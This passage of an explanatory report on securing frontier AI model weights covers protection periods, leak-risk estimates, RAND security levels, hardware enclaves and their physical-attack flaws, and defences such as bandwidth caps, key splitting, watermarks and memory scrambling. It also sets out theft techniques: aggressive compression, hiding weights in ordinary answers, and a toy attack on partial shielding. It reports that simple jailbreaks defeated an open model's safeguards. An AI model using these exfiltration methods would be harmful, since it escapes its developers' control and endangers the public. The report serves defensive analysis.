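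### Danger

A model that can help with a cyberattack today can still do so after better models appear. Mythos Preview is a recent example of what is at stake. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without human help. Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders instead of releasing it generally, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

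The danger of a stolen copy depends on what other models attackers can get. In April 2026, according to Anthropic, no other model could do what Mythos Preview did, so a thief would have gained capabilities unavailable elsewhere. After August, attackers could download GLM-5.3, and Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in warnings about open ones, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of earlier open models. A theft of Mythos Preview in October would therefore have added much less danger than one in April.

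The danger of a stolen model also depends on how well defenders have prepared. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have anything similar. Defenders lose that time if a model is stolen on the first day.

Preparation can also take longer than the lag. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) studied Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3 used the fixes to identify the underlying flaws and build attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. Opening a web page was enough to let the attacker read the files on a user's computer. Firefox is relatively easy to update, but a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can, according to one critic in The Next Web's *Open-weight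 AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The article also notes that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against a break-in, so widely available models can help defenders too.

For biological weapons, preparation means vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and checks on orders of synthetic DNA, many of which take years to put in place. The cyber lags can't be used to estimate how soon a dangerous biological ability will become common, and AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities.

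### Why the half-life does not apply to harm

Suppose that with a stolen model, a criminal group can carry out one serious attack a month. If harm followed the commercial curve, the rate would halve every six months, and the group would carry out about eight attacks in two years. Two simple cases give very different results:

- No open model gains the same ability for two years, and the victims do not improve their defences. The group carries out 24 attacks.
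- An equivalent open model appears after four months, and the group could have used it just as well. The theft is responsible for only the first four attacks.

The curve is too low in the first case and too high in the second. The added harm from a theft stays about the same until a free equivalent appears or defenders close the gap, and then it drops suddenly. Before that drop, the harm can also rise if the thief trains the model further or finds better tools for it.

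Even a small remaining chance of harm on the scale of an epidemic is serious, so a developer can't ignore the last few per cent of the risk as it might ignore the last few per cent of revenue.

### Months or years?

How long the weights need protection therefore depends on the model's most dangerous ability as well as its price:

| Weights | How long they need protection |
|---|---|
| A model that open models already match in every important respect | Hardly at all |
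| A model that is ahead only in ordinary commercial work | About 6 to 12 months |
| A model with a new ability to carry out cyberattacks | Until defenders have fixed the main weaknesses or an open model can do the same, which could take months or years |
| A model that gives substantial help with biological weapons | Years, because defences are slow to build |
| An unreleased model that speeds up AI research | As long as it remains ahead of what rivals have, possibly years |

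These periods are judgements rather than measurements. The 6-to-12-month range allows for Epoch's stricter test and for the possibility that public benchmarks understate the gap. For cyberattacks, the record so far suggests that open models catch up in four to eight months, but it covers only a few models from a few companies, and any of those companies could stop publishing.

A developer also has to choose how to protect a model before it knows all of the model's abilities. Testers may find a dangerous ability months after the weights have gone to an outside host, and further training can add others. A model that seemed to need protection for six months may therefore need it for years, while the host still has the encrypted file.

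## How much assurance do frontier weights need?

A model may need protection for six months or for several years, and someone will probably find flaws in the enclave during that time. The developer has to decide what chance of a leak it can accept, and then find out whether an enclave keeps the chance below that limit.

For a secret that the owner can replace, the loss depends largely on the speed of the repair. Suppose a thief with a stolen password takes $10,000 a day from a company's account. The company loses $100,000 if it changes the password after ten days, but $50,000 if it changes it after five. Once a thief has a complete copy of a model's weights, however, a repair saves nothing, whether it comes a day or two months later.

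### The chance of a leak

A rough estimate of the risk needs three numbers:

- λ (lambda), the average number of usable breaks per year, meaning flaws that would let a capable attacker extract the weights;
- q, the chance that an attacker does extract them before the fix reaches the machine;
- T, the number of years for which the weights need protection.

On average, λq breaks a year end in a theft, which makes λqT over the whole period. If breaks occur at random and independently of each other, the chance of at least one leak is

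P = 1 − exp(−λqT)

If there is one usable break a year and each carries a 5 per cent chance of theft, then over two years λqT is 0.1 and P is 9.5 per cent. To keep the risk down to 1 per cent over the same period, λq has to be about 0.005 a year. That could mean one break a year with a 1 in 200 chance of theft each time, or one break every ten years with a 1 in 20 chance.

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured q. Intel completed four more recoveries in the two years after February 2024, so one usable break a year is not an absurd guess. But some of those flaws might not have exposed a model's weights, and nobody can count the flaws that only attackers know about.

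Flaws that the chip maker doesn't know about limit what faster patching can achieve. The SGX flaws of August 2022 left some machines exposed for at least 359 days, 247 of them before the public knew. If a theft was equally likely on each of those days, installing the fix on the day of disclosure would have reduced q from 5 to 3.4 per cent, and the two-year risk from 9.5 to 6.6 per cent. The days after disclosure were probably more dangerous, because more people knew about the flaws. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that an attacker could plant a flaw at a supplier. The attacker would know about it from the first day, and the chip maker might never find out.

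The risk of a leak also depends on the number of sites. If a developer sends its weights to ten independent sites, each with a 1 per cent risk, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6 per cent. Sites that use the same processor aren't independent, because they share its flaws. If one group attacks all ten with the same flaw and succeeds either everywhere or nowhere, the total risk stays at 1 per cent. If each host is a separate potential thief, one flaw gives all ten an opportunity at once, and the total is again close to 9.6 per cent.

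Shared flaws do more harm when one protection is supposed to back up another. If two locks each fail 10 per cent of the time, both fail together only 1 per cent of the time when their failures are independent, but up to 10 per cent when the same trick opens both. TEE.fail came close to being such a trick, because it got past both Intel's and NVIDIA's attestation.

### How low should the limit be?

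For a purely commercial model, the developer can treat the question like insurance. If the model's remaining advantage over free alternatives is worth $870 million and, in the worst case, a theft on the first day destroys all of it, a 9.5 per cent risk of theft costs the developer about $83 million on average. A 1 per cent risk costs about $9 million, so the developer could justify spending up to $74 million to reduce the risk from 9.5 to 1 per cent.

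This calculation sets the limit too high for a dangerous model, because most of the victims would be outside the company. In a 2025 essay for IFP, an American think tank, Sella Nevo of RAND argues that AI companies bear only a fraction of the harm from a compromised system. They also compete so closely that a company puts itself at a disadvantage if it spends heavily on security when its rivals don't. What a developer itself stands to gain or lose is therefore a poor guide to how much security such a model needs.

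A developer can't confirm from experience that a risk is this low. To be 95 per cent confident that attackers exploit fewer than one break in 200, the developer would have to observe about 600 breaks without a theft. At one break a year, this would take 600 years, and the developer might not notice a theft. The evidence has to come instead from examining the design and deliberately attacking it.

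### RAND's five security levels

Both λ and q depend on the attacker. A flaw that takes a million dollars to exploit is not a usable break for a student, but it is for an intelligence service. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* therefore defines its levels by the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
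| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

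An attack's monetary cost alone is a poor measure of its difficulty. The device for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000, within the SL1 budget, but the attack also required a team of specialists and access to the server.

The levels apply to a whole organisation, including its staff, buildings and suppliers, so no processor can reach SL4 by itself. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends enclaves for SL4 and SL5 where they are available, on condition that they include protection against physical attacks and that the code inside is fixed in advance, audited and signed. TEE.fail showed that Intel's and AMD's enclaves don't meet the condition on physical attacks. For SL5, RAND also recommends that the developer employ experts to look for unknown flaws in everything that protects the weights.

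Nevo's essay for IFP estimates that protection against the most capable states is years away, even if American national security depended on it. No existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it at that level, and full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in March 2025, wants AI developers to be able to adopt SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft of the standard, and it concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It is meant mainly for a company that is close to automating its own AI research.

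The draft identifies several gaps in today's AI chips. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation and code checking depend on the processor's enclave, so a break in the processor can undermine the GPU too. Current chips also can't stop an attacker from combining individually authorised operations into a sequence that leaks data. New security features take years to develop, and Thiergart and colleagues advise AI companies to approach chip makers while a chip's design can still be changed.

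Work on the lower levels is also at an early stage. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop at NIST, the American standards institute, lists talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a CAISI framework for AI data centres (NIST, 2026). *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft published the same month, compares AI data centres with older supercomputing centres. NIST took comments on it until 25 September.

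### What AI companies have committed to

The leading companies' policies call for stronger security for more capable models. According to Gekker and colleagues, Google DeepMind's framework specifies enclaves for its highest-risk models. Policies that use Anthropic's AI Safety Levels require stronger controls, possibly including enclaves, from level 4 up. OpenAI has called for AI chips with this kind of protection.

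IFP's essay is much more critical. It notes that DeepMind planned only SL2, a level that doesn't cover criminal syndicates or insiders, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. It also found no concrete security measures in OpenAI's plans for models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. These policies date from 2025 or earlier, and the companies revise them from time to time. But IAPS's *After Mythos*, a set of policy proposals from an American think tank, still describes most frontier companies as vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals.

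A commitment to use enclaves also doesn't determine how well the weights are protected. A company could keep the commitment by running a model in an enclave in its own guarded building or at a customer's site where the customer can open the server.

### What a security certificate tests

Buyers of security hardware often rely on certificates. FIPS 140-3, an American and Canadian standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys, has four levels. They cover software and access rules too, but the physical requirements differ most:

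| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show signs of tampering |
| 3 | A strong case, and circuits that erase unprotected keys if someone opens it |
| 4 | Detection of intrusion from any direction, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

Thiergart and colleagues require at least level 3 for the devices that encrypt traffic between SL5 sites. But Gekker and colleagues point out that the standard's designers did not explicitly plan for attacks by states, so even a certified device may need further protection.

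Common Criteria, an international scheme, includes a vulnerability analysis with five levels. A laboratory looks for possible attacks, tests them and gives each one points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. Suppose the easiest working attack on a product takes one expert (6 points) up to a month (4), with moderately difficult access (4), specialised equipment (4) and only public information (0), for a total of 18. To pass level 3, a product must have no working attack below 14 points. The threshold is 20 for level 4 and 25 for level 5, so this product passes level 3 but fails level 4.

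The scale stops well short of RAND's SL5 attackers, the most capable states, which can assign 1,000 people to a target for years. An attack that requires more than six months (19 points) and experts from several fields (8) scores 27 before the laboratory adds points for access or equipment. A product that is vulnerable to such an attack may therefore still pass the highest level.

A certificate applies to a particular version of a product under stated conditions. When the maker patches a flaw, the operator may have to choose between the version the laboratory tested and the one with the fix. The stated conditions can include guards who keep attackers away from the machine, in which case TEE.fail would not count against the product. The laboratory evaluates only what the maker submits, so a certificate for a device that stores keys doesn't cover the GPU that holds the decrypted weights.

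Outside classified sites, security standards for data centres rarely recommend enough protection against emanations, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*. Emanations are stray electromagnetic signals that an attacker may be able to use to reconstruct data.

### The case for enclaves

The best argument for enclaves is that weights are often easier to steal without them. Suppose 100 employees of a cloud company could read a server's memory, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year. Over two years, the risk of theft by these employees alone is about 18 per cent. An enclave that stops all of them would be a clear improvement even if it had a 9.5 per cent risk of its own.

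Enclaves also stop many remote intruders, because an intruder who controls the operating system still needs a flaw in the enclave to reach the weights. Patching removes many such flaws.

Companies can use this protection now, while stronger hardware is years away. Google DeepMind has taken part in a trial with a proprietary model, and Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring enclaves into their regular AI services. They add that enclaves could encourage competition in security, because a company can prove to outsiders that it uses them. The same hardware can also keep customers' data from the AI company, which customers want.

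The specialists who took part in a workshop for *AI Security Priorities* broadly share this view. The 14 participants rated the importance of dozens of possible projects, and enclaves for AI came fourth. They agreed unusually closely about enclaves, with ratings that had a standard deviation of 0.52 on a five-point scale, compared with an average of 0.89 for all projects. However, the group was small and the organisers found its members largely through professional networks, so the ranking may not represent the whole field.

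### The case against relying on them alone

The critics object to relying on an enclave alone when the host may be the attacker, because the host has the physical access that chip makers exclude from their threat models. They don't usually argue that enclaves are useless.

Some descriptions of enclaves omit this limit. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, an online guide, repeats a claim by Vaultody, which holds digital assets for customers, that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". TEE.fail shows that the claim is wrong for the server processors that would hold a frontier model.

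The critics' other main objection is that complex processors keep turning out to have new flaws, like those exploited in the attacks on SGX that van Schaik and colleagues surveyed. Server processors contain billions of transistors and are designed to run almost any program quickly. For speed, they let programs share caches and other circuits, which can reveal what an enclave is doing. Patches remove particular leaks, but the sharing remains because the processor would be much slower without it. Gekker and colleagues favour enclaves but note that even the most advanced ones depend on dozens of components.

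Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides comparing enclaves with different alternatives. If a model is going to run on a cloud company's servers anyway, an enclave adds protection with little downside. But if the weights would otherwise stay in the developer's own building, and the developer sends them to a customer because an enclave is available, the 9.5 per cent is an additional risk. *AI Security Priorities* lists such deployments, on customers' servers and on internet providers' equipment, among the attractions of enclaves, but the developer has least control there over who can touch the machine.

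### A device built only to hold weights

The same workshop ranked another project eighth: a secure weight module, a proposed device that would store a model's weights and do all of its calculations inside a tamper-resistant case. Banks already use hardware security modules, which keep keys inside a protected box and perform only a few operations with them. A secure weight module would do the same for a whole model. It would work roughly as follows:

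1. The developer checks the module's attestation and sends it the encrypted weights.
2. The module decrypts them and writes them once into a memory area reserved for weights.
3. A user's prompt goes into a separate area, which also holds the intermediate results and the answer.
4. Fixed circuits combine the weights with the prompt. No instruction exists for copying a weight into the area for prompts and answers.
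5. An independent monitor raises an alarm if the chip does anything invalid, and sensors trigger the erasure of secrets if someone tries to open the case.

The module would have no operating system, driver or general-purpose instructions, so an attacker would have much less to exploit. Engineers might be able to prove mathematically that parts of the design are correct, which is probably impractical for an ordinary server processor.

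Fixed circuits are harder to repair, though, because the operator has to replace the module if the flaw is in the circuits. The firmware would still need updates and the keys would still need replacing, and Gekker and colleagues warn that these updates must not create new vulnerabilities. The module would reduce λ, but the breaks that did occur might have no patch.

Even if attackers can't read the weights, they can use the model's answers to train a similar model, which is called distillation. To make this harder, the module could return only the most likely next words instead of a probability for every word, add small random errors, or flag suspicious series of questions. Cryptographers spent decades working out which operations a bank's module can safely perform, but no comparable research exists for AI models. *AI Security Priorities* calls this an unsolved problem for many uses.

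No such module exists yet. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against the most capable states would take 18 months to four years to develop, and Gekker and colleagues expect the complete device to be several years from production. The module would have to contain something close to a full GPU, whereas a bank's module contains fairly simple chips. Large models would be harder still to protect, since the 744-gigabyte model in the test of GLM-5.1 needed eight GPUs. The calculations would have to run in one very large module or across several with protected connections.

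*AI Security Priorities* gives no price. It sets a target of less than a 10 per cent slowdown, and it rates cost-effectiveness by dividing a project's importance by the effort required and by the number of existing projects plus one. The secure weight module scores 0.03 and enclaves score 0.02, while a public collection of security guides scores 2.29. Both projects score low mostly because they are hard and, especially for enclaves, because many people already work on them. The scores don't measure whether a module would be worth its price to a developer with a particularly dangerous model.

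Some of the people behind these rankings have a financial interest in AI security. Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits to AI companies. Lahav and Omer Nevo co-founded the company and own shares in it. Everett Smith co-founded Watertight AI, which makes monitoring tools for AI agents. The disclosure statement acknowledges that both companies could benefit from the recommendations, and independent reviewers at RAND checked the work with this in mind. The disclosed conflicts mainly concern audits, standards and agent monitoring rather than enclaves or weight modules. But Irregular has also written about enclaves with Anthropic, and developers who adopt enclaves will need someone to test them.

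### Will AI find flaws faster than companies can fix them?

AI models could raise λ by finding flaws that people have missed, as Claude Mythos Preview has already done for defenders. In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (July 2026), Nevo described cyberattacks as the most imminent danger from AI and expected the models' abilities to keep improving. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* predicts that attackers will soon have models that can find unknown flaws, and urges organisations to find and fix those flaws first.

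If λ doubles to two breaks a year and q stays at 5 per cent, the two-year risk rises from 9.5 to 18 per cent. To get back to 9.5 per cent, the developer would have to halve q.

This evidence is about ordinary software, but it is relevant to enclaves because their trusted computing base includes a lot of such software. It is weaker evidence about flaws in the processor itself, which researchers often find by measuring a real chip. Chip makers also have an advantage over outside attackers in finding these flaws, since they can have an AI model search their confidential designs before a product goes on sale.

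AI may help attackers more once a fix is public, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox suggest. Suppose that, without AI, attackers need 30 days to work out an attack from a fix, and operators install the fix after 52 days, the median delay for BIOS updates to reach the manufacturers' websites. The machines are then exposed for 22 days. If AI reduces the attackers' work to one day, the exposure rises to 51 days. Operators would have to install the fix within 23 days to bring the exposure back down to 22 days.

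AI can also help write and test fixes, but manufacturers still have to release them and operators have to install them. So for the next few years, AI will probably increase the risk at sites that patch slowly. Later, it could reduce the risk from software if developers use it to remove most flaws before release. But it can't remove the weakness behind TEE.fail from processors already in use.

### Which models can today's enclaves protect?

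The table below combines these points. The required levels are judgements, and the last column assumes that the operator has installed every patch and that the developer's key server requires them.

| Likely attacker | Model | Assurance needed | What current enclaves provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs and opportunists | One that open models already match | SL1 or SL2 | More than enough |
| Criminals, or a dishonest administrator at a cloud company | One that is ahead only in commercial work | About SL3, with a leak risk of a few per cent at most | A large part of the protection, if the cloud company guards the machines |
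| A customer or evaluator who hosts the model | One that is ahead only in commercial work | Resistance to physical attacks that cost thousands of dollars | Protection from the host's software, but not from a device on the memory connection |
| A state hacking group | One with a new ability to carry out cyberattacks | SL4, with a leak risk of about 1 per cent or less over the whole period | One useful layer, which fails RAND's condition on physical attacks |
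| A top-priority operation by a leading state | One that substantially helps with biological weapons or automates AI research | SL5, with the lowest risk that the developer can achieve | Far too little, and no available product is sufficient |

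## Which designs limit the loss when an enclave fails?

Today's enclaves can't fully protect a dangerous model, so a developer should assume that an attacker will one day read everything inside an enclave, and ask what else the attacker would need to steal a working model.

### Keeping the machines in a guarded building

If the model runs in the developer's own building, an evaluator or customer who wants to attach a device to the server, as TEE.fail requires, also has to get the device past the guards. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes a system for processing users' data in enclaves that combines two protections in the same way. The data is exposed only if the chip maker's guarantees fail and someone has also compromised the rest of the platform.

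In the illustrative case from the last section, an enclave had a 9.5 per cent chance of a leak over two years. If the building's security stops 95 per cent of the attackers who could exploit the enclave, the chance falls to about 0.5 per cent. This assumes that the two protections fail independently, which is doubtful for the strongest attackers, because an intelligence service that can find a flaw in a processor can probably also recruit a technician.

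The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues shows what such a building might require. The systems that use the weights run in an isolated network zone within a single facility. (The draft calls this zone a "Weight Enclave", but it is a guarded network, not a processor feature.) Everyone enters through interlocking doors, and at least two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if protected material is in the open, or 15 minutes if it is locked away. The 5-minute limit seems right for a running server, since the TEE.fail attack takes an estimated 15 minutes.

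An outsider can use the model in three ways:

| Arrangement | What an outsider who can break the enclave still lacks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sends the weights to the outsider's site | Nothing | The developer gives up control of the machine |
| The outsider works at a guarded facility | Time alone with the server, and a way to take the weights out | Travel, staff and space, and the outsider has to bring its data |
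| The outsider sends prompts over a network | Physical access to the server | The outsider depends on a connection and on the developer's machines |

If the developer guards the machines, it could attack the enclave to read an evaluator's secret test questions. A facility guarded by both the developer and the evaluator reduces this risk. If the questions leak, the evaluator can at least write new ones.

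### Limiting what can leave the building

A thief who can read the weights still has to get them out of the data centre. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that limiting outbound data therefore limits how much can be stolen, whatever flaw the thief used. If only 10 gigabytes leave the data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes.

A model with a trillion weights at 8 bits each takes up 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte. At 1 gigabit per second, sending it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit per second, it takes about 93 days.

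A thief can shorten these times by compressing the weights. Developers normally compress a model only as far as it still runs well, but a thief can go further and repair the damage with extra training, as Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. They compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then trained it on a billion tokens (fragments of words), roughly 0.01 per cent of its original training data. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent.

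For a model with a trillion weights, the times would be:

| Outbound rate | At 8 bits per weight (1 TB) | At 1.15 bits per weight (144 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 19 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 32 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 13 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 133 days |

Nobody has published such a test on a frontier model. A 7-billion-weight model lost more of its ability, with its score falling from 70.5 to 61.2 per cent at 2.26 bits per weight, though Brown and colleagues gave it only a twentieth as much extra training. Their measurements on Llama-3-70B suggest that large models may compress further, to as little as 0.1 bits per weight. At that size, the trillion-weight model would take 28 hours to send at 1 megabit per second. But the Llama measurements covered only how closely the compressed weights matched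 the originals, not how well the compressed model worked.

A limit on how fast data can leave has to sit outside the enclave, because an attacker who controls the enclave can switch off any limit in its software. Thiergart and colleagues call for hardware at the edge of the isolated network that caps the outbound data rate, so that the cap holds even if nobody notices the theft. The hardware also has to be physically outside the attacker's control, because a hostile host could bypass it by plugging in another cable.

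A thief can also hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers. Brown and colleagues estimate the number of days this takes as

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

Here M is the size of the model in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. For a model like GPT-4, the estimate assumes 28.8 trillion bits, up to 200,000 accounts and a share of up to 0.1. If each account receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits, the theft takes 6,000 days without compression and 188 days if the model is compressed to 1/32 of its original size. If each account also receives one image a day, stealing the compressed model takes less than four days.

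*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) states that Anthropic already limits outbound data. The paper recommends that each outgoing message match an incoming request. It also recommends checking users' identities, which makes it harder to open thousands of false accounts.

No practical bandwidth limit can stop a thief from sending out a data key, which passes through a 1-megabit-per-second connection in about a quarter of a millisecond. The encrypted weights therefore have to be stored behind the limit too, because if a copy is in ordinary cloud storage, the thief needs to send out only the key.

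An outbound limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. Brown and colleagues exclude this case by assuming the thief is not a physical insider. The limit is therefore useful mainly in a building that controls what people carry in and out.

How low a developer can set the output limit depends on the service. If 100 million users each receive 240,000 bits a day, the service sends an average of 278 megabits per second, enough to move the uncompressed terabyte in eight hours. A team of evaluators needs far less output. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* notes that text usually compresses much better than weights, so a developer can compress the answers and set a lower limit. It also proposes that the most capable model should only answer short questions from a weaker one, which then writes the full text for the user.

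### Splitting the weights or the key

A developer could divide a model among eight machines, each with an eighth of the layers, so that a thief who breaks into one gets only a fragment. But eight enclaves of the same design share the same flaws, so a thief who has found a way into one can repeat it on the other seven. If each machine had a 5 per cent chance of a break in a year, the chance of losing the whole model could be close to 5 per cent, the same as for one machine. If the breaks were independent, it would be about 4 in 100 billion.

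Enclaves of different designs are less likely to fail together, according to *TeeDAO* (2026), which proposes a system that combines them. If two designs each hold half the model, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being broken, a thief has a 0.25 per cent chance of getting both halves. If each holds a complete copy, breaking either is enough, and the risk rises to 9.75 per cent. *TeeDAO* therefore recommends splitting a secret into shares, as the messaging app Signal does in its key-recovery system, SVR3.

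A secret digit, 7, can be split into shares held by two enclaves. One stores a random digit, 4, and the other stores 3. Adding the shares and keeping only the last digit gives 7, but neither share alone reveals anything about the secret. The owner can also replace the shares regularly, for example with 9 and 8, which add up to 17 and give 7 again. A thief who took the old 4 last year and takes the new 8 today gets 12, which gives 2 instead of 7.

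Splitting a key into shares works well while the key is stored, but the enclave that runs the model needs the complete key to decrypt its part of the weights. Splitting therefore protects the key server better than it protects the running model.

Weights are harder to refresh than keys. If a tiny model multiplies its input by 3 and then by 4, a developer can replace these weights with 6 and 2, and the model still multiplies by 12. Someone who combines the old 3 with the new 2 gets a model that multiplies by 6 instead. Brown and colleagues tried a version of this on real models, but found that an attacker can convert differently refreshed copies of a layer back to a common form. They recovered a usable layer with tens of training steps, although recovering the whole model was much harder.

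Splitting the weights between enclaves from different vendors doesn't protect against every attack. TEE.fail works on both Intel's and AMD's processors, so a host with physical access could collect both halves. Splitting also makes the service less reliable. If each of eight machines works 99 per cent of the time and the model needs all of them, it is available only 92 per cent of the time.

A developer can also reduce the number of enclaves that see the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which only the GPU's enclave can obtain the data key. The processor passes on encrypted data that it can't read, so a break in its enclave would not expose the weights. Current NVIDIA GPUs still depend on the processor for some of their protection, but Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that removes this dependence.

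### Lending the key instead of giving it away

A key server can lend the data key for a fixed period, such as 24 hours. The enclave has to attest again before the lease ends, and if the key server refuses to renew it, the enclave erases the key and the weights. This prevents a machine that attested before a flaw became public from running without the fix after its lease ends.

The rule constrains only enclaves that still work as intended, so a thief who has already extracted the key can ignore the lease. The enclave also needs a clock that the host can't set back, or the host could extend the lease indefinitely.

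Leases work best together with other rules, each of which interrupts the service in its own way:

| Rule | What the attacker then lacks | Cost in availability |
|---|---|---|
| 24-hour leases | A machine that keeps the weights for weeks after a flaw becomes public | The model stops if the key server is unreachable when a lease ends |
| No keys for out-of-date machines | A machine with a known flaw that can still obtain the key | The model waits for the operator to install each fix |
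| A prepared shutdown on the day a flaw is announced | The days between the announcement and the fix | With four flaws in two years and three days for each, about 1.6 per cent of the time |
| No encrypted copy left on site | A file to decrypt when someone finds a new flaw years later | Each start needs a new delivery, which takes 2.2 hours for 1 TB at 1 gigabit per second |

The developer needs to decide in advance who can order a shutdown, test that it works and tell customers how long the model may be unavailable. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to approve critical operations on the weights. That makes sense for starting the model, but one person should probably be enough to stop it, because the second may be asleep when news of the failure arrives. A hostile host can block the order to stop, but the model still shuts down when its lease expires.

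If the host has kept an encrypted copy of the weights anyway, using a separate data key for each site and period limits the damage, because a key stolen from one site can't open another site's file. But these rules don't protect against a flaw that only the attacker knows about.

### Marking each recipient's copy

If ten hosts receive the same model, the developer can mark each copy differently by slightly changing a few weights, much as film studios use traitor tracing. If a copy leaks and the developer obtains it, the developer can identify which host it came from and stop supplying that host, though this doesn't undo the leak.

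Brown and colleagues tested a 128-bit mark that records when and where a copy was made, for example on which server. They spread it over randomly chosen weights in one layer, using an error-correcting code. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on one GPU. After they fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens, less than 3 per cent of the raw bits were wrong, and they could still recover the complete mark. The training run was short, and they did not test whether the mark survives a thief's deliberate attempt to remove it.

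To read this kind of mark, the developer needs the stolen file. Other marks, often called fingerprints, show up in the model's behaviour, so the developer can look for them by sending questions to a suspicious service. Several studies tested whether such fingerprints survive fine-tuning:

- *EverTracer* (2025) used three datasets of 6,000 to 52,000 examples. The detection rate of an older method, HashChain, fell to nearly zero, and another gave inconsistent results. EverTracer's own fingerprint remained easy to detect.
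- *KinGuard* (2026) found that the same kind of training erased one older fingerprint completely and made another unreliable. Merging the model with another one also quickly erased both. KinGuard's own fingerprint held up better.
- *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) fine-tuned marked models on two datasets, and most kept their fingerprints. The marks also survived quantisation.

The newer methods are clearly more durable than some of the older ones, but the researchers in each study tested their own method. Surviving ordinary fine-tuning is also easier than surviving removal attempts by a thief who knows the method. A fingerprint that proves who made a model doesn't necessarily show which recipient leaked it. Two hosts who compare their copies may be able to find the weights that differ and obscure both fingerprints.

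### Scrambling the weights in memory

CloakLM, the software by Jain and colleagues that scatters a model around the GPU's memory, is meant for a thief who can copy that memory but doesn't know how the weights are arranged. It works in three ways:

1. It fills the connection between processor and GPU with harmless traffic, which slows a thief who is using the same connection.
2. It loads the layers in random order.
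3. It places each 2-megabyte block of weights at a random position in the GPU's memory, and can move the blocks again while the model runs.

The program that runs the model has a map of the blocks, so it can still find them all. Without CloakLM, the researchers rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model from a copy of memory in about eight hours by trying different orders of the pieces. With CloakLM, they could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time. Copying 48 gigabytes over the connection took more than 8 minutes instead of 45 seconds. They measured no slowdown in the model's answers, although loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte.

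The extra minutes hardly matter to a thief who has a whole night. The scrambling helps more, but how much depends on how clever the attack is. Jain and colleagues tried many arrangements by brute force, but Brown and colleagues' work on disguised layers suggests an attacker may find mathematical shortcuts. An attacker who controls the host's software can also read the map of the scrambling along with the weights.

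### Keeping only a small secret in the enclave

Some developers want to put models in cars, phones or customers' offices, where the GPUs have no enclave. Partial shielding is an attempt to make this safe. The GPU holds a scrambled version of the weights, and a small enclave on the CPU holds the secret order needed to use them. For each step, the enclave adds random noise to the data, puts the numbers in the secret order and sends them to the GPU. It then subtracts the effect of the noise from the GPU's result.

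Calculating that effect for new noise takes as much work as the GPU's own step. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) reports tests in which an 8-billion-parameter model protected with fresh noise took 187 seconds to produce its first word fragment. Designers are therefore tempted to prepare a few noise patterns in advance and reuse them in random mixtures, which cut the wait to 3.6 seconds.

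The reuse gives away the secret order. In a toy version with three numbers and one noise pattern, the pattern is (1, 2, 4), and the secret order is third, first, second. The attacker controls the machine and can choose what the enclave processes:

1. The attacker submits (0, 0, 0). The enclave adds three times the pattern, which gives (3, 6, 12), and sends out (12, 3, 6). The attacker now knows that the noise always has the proportions 4 : 1 : 2.
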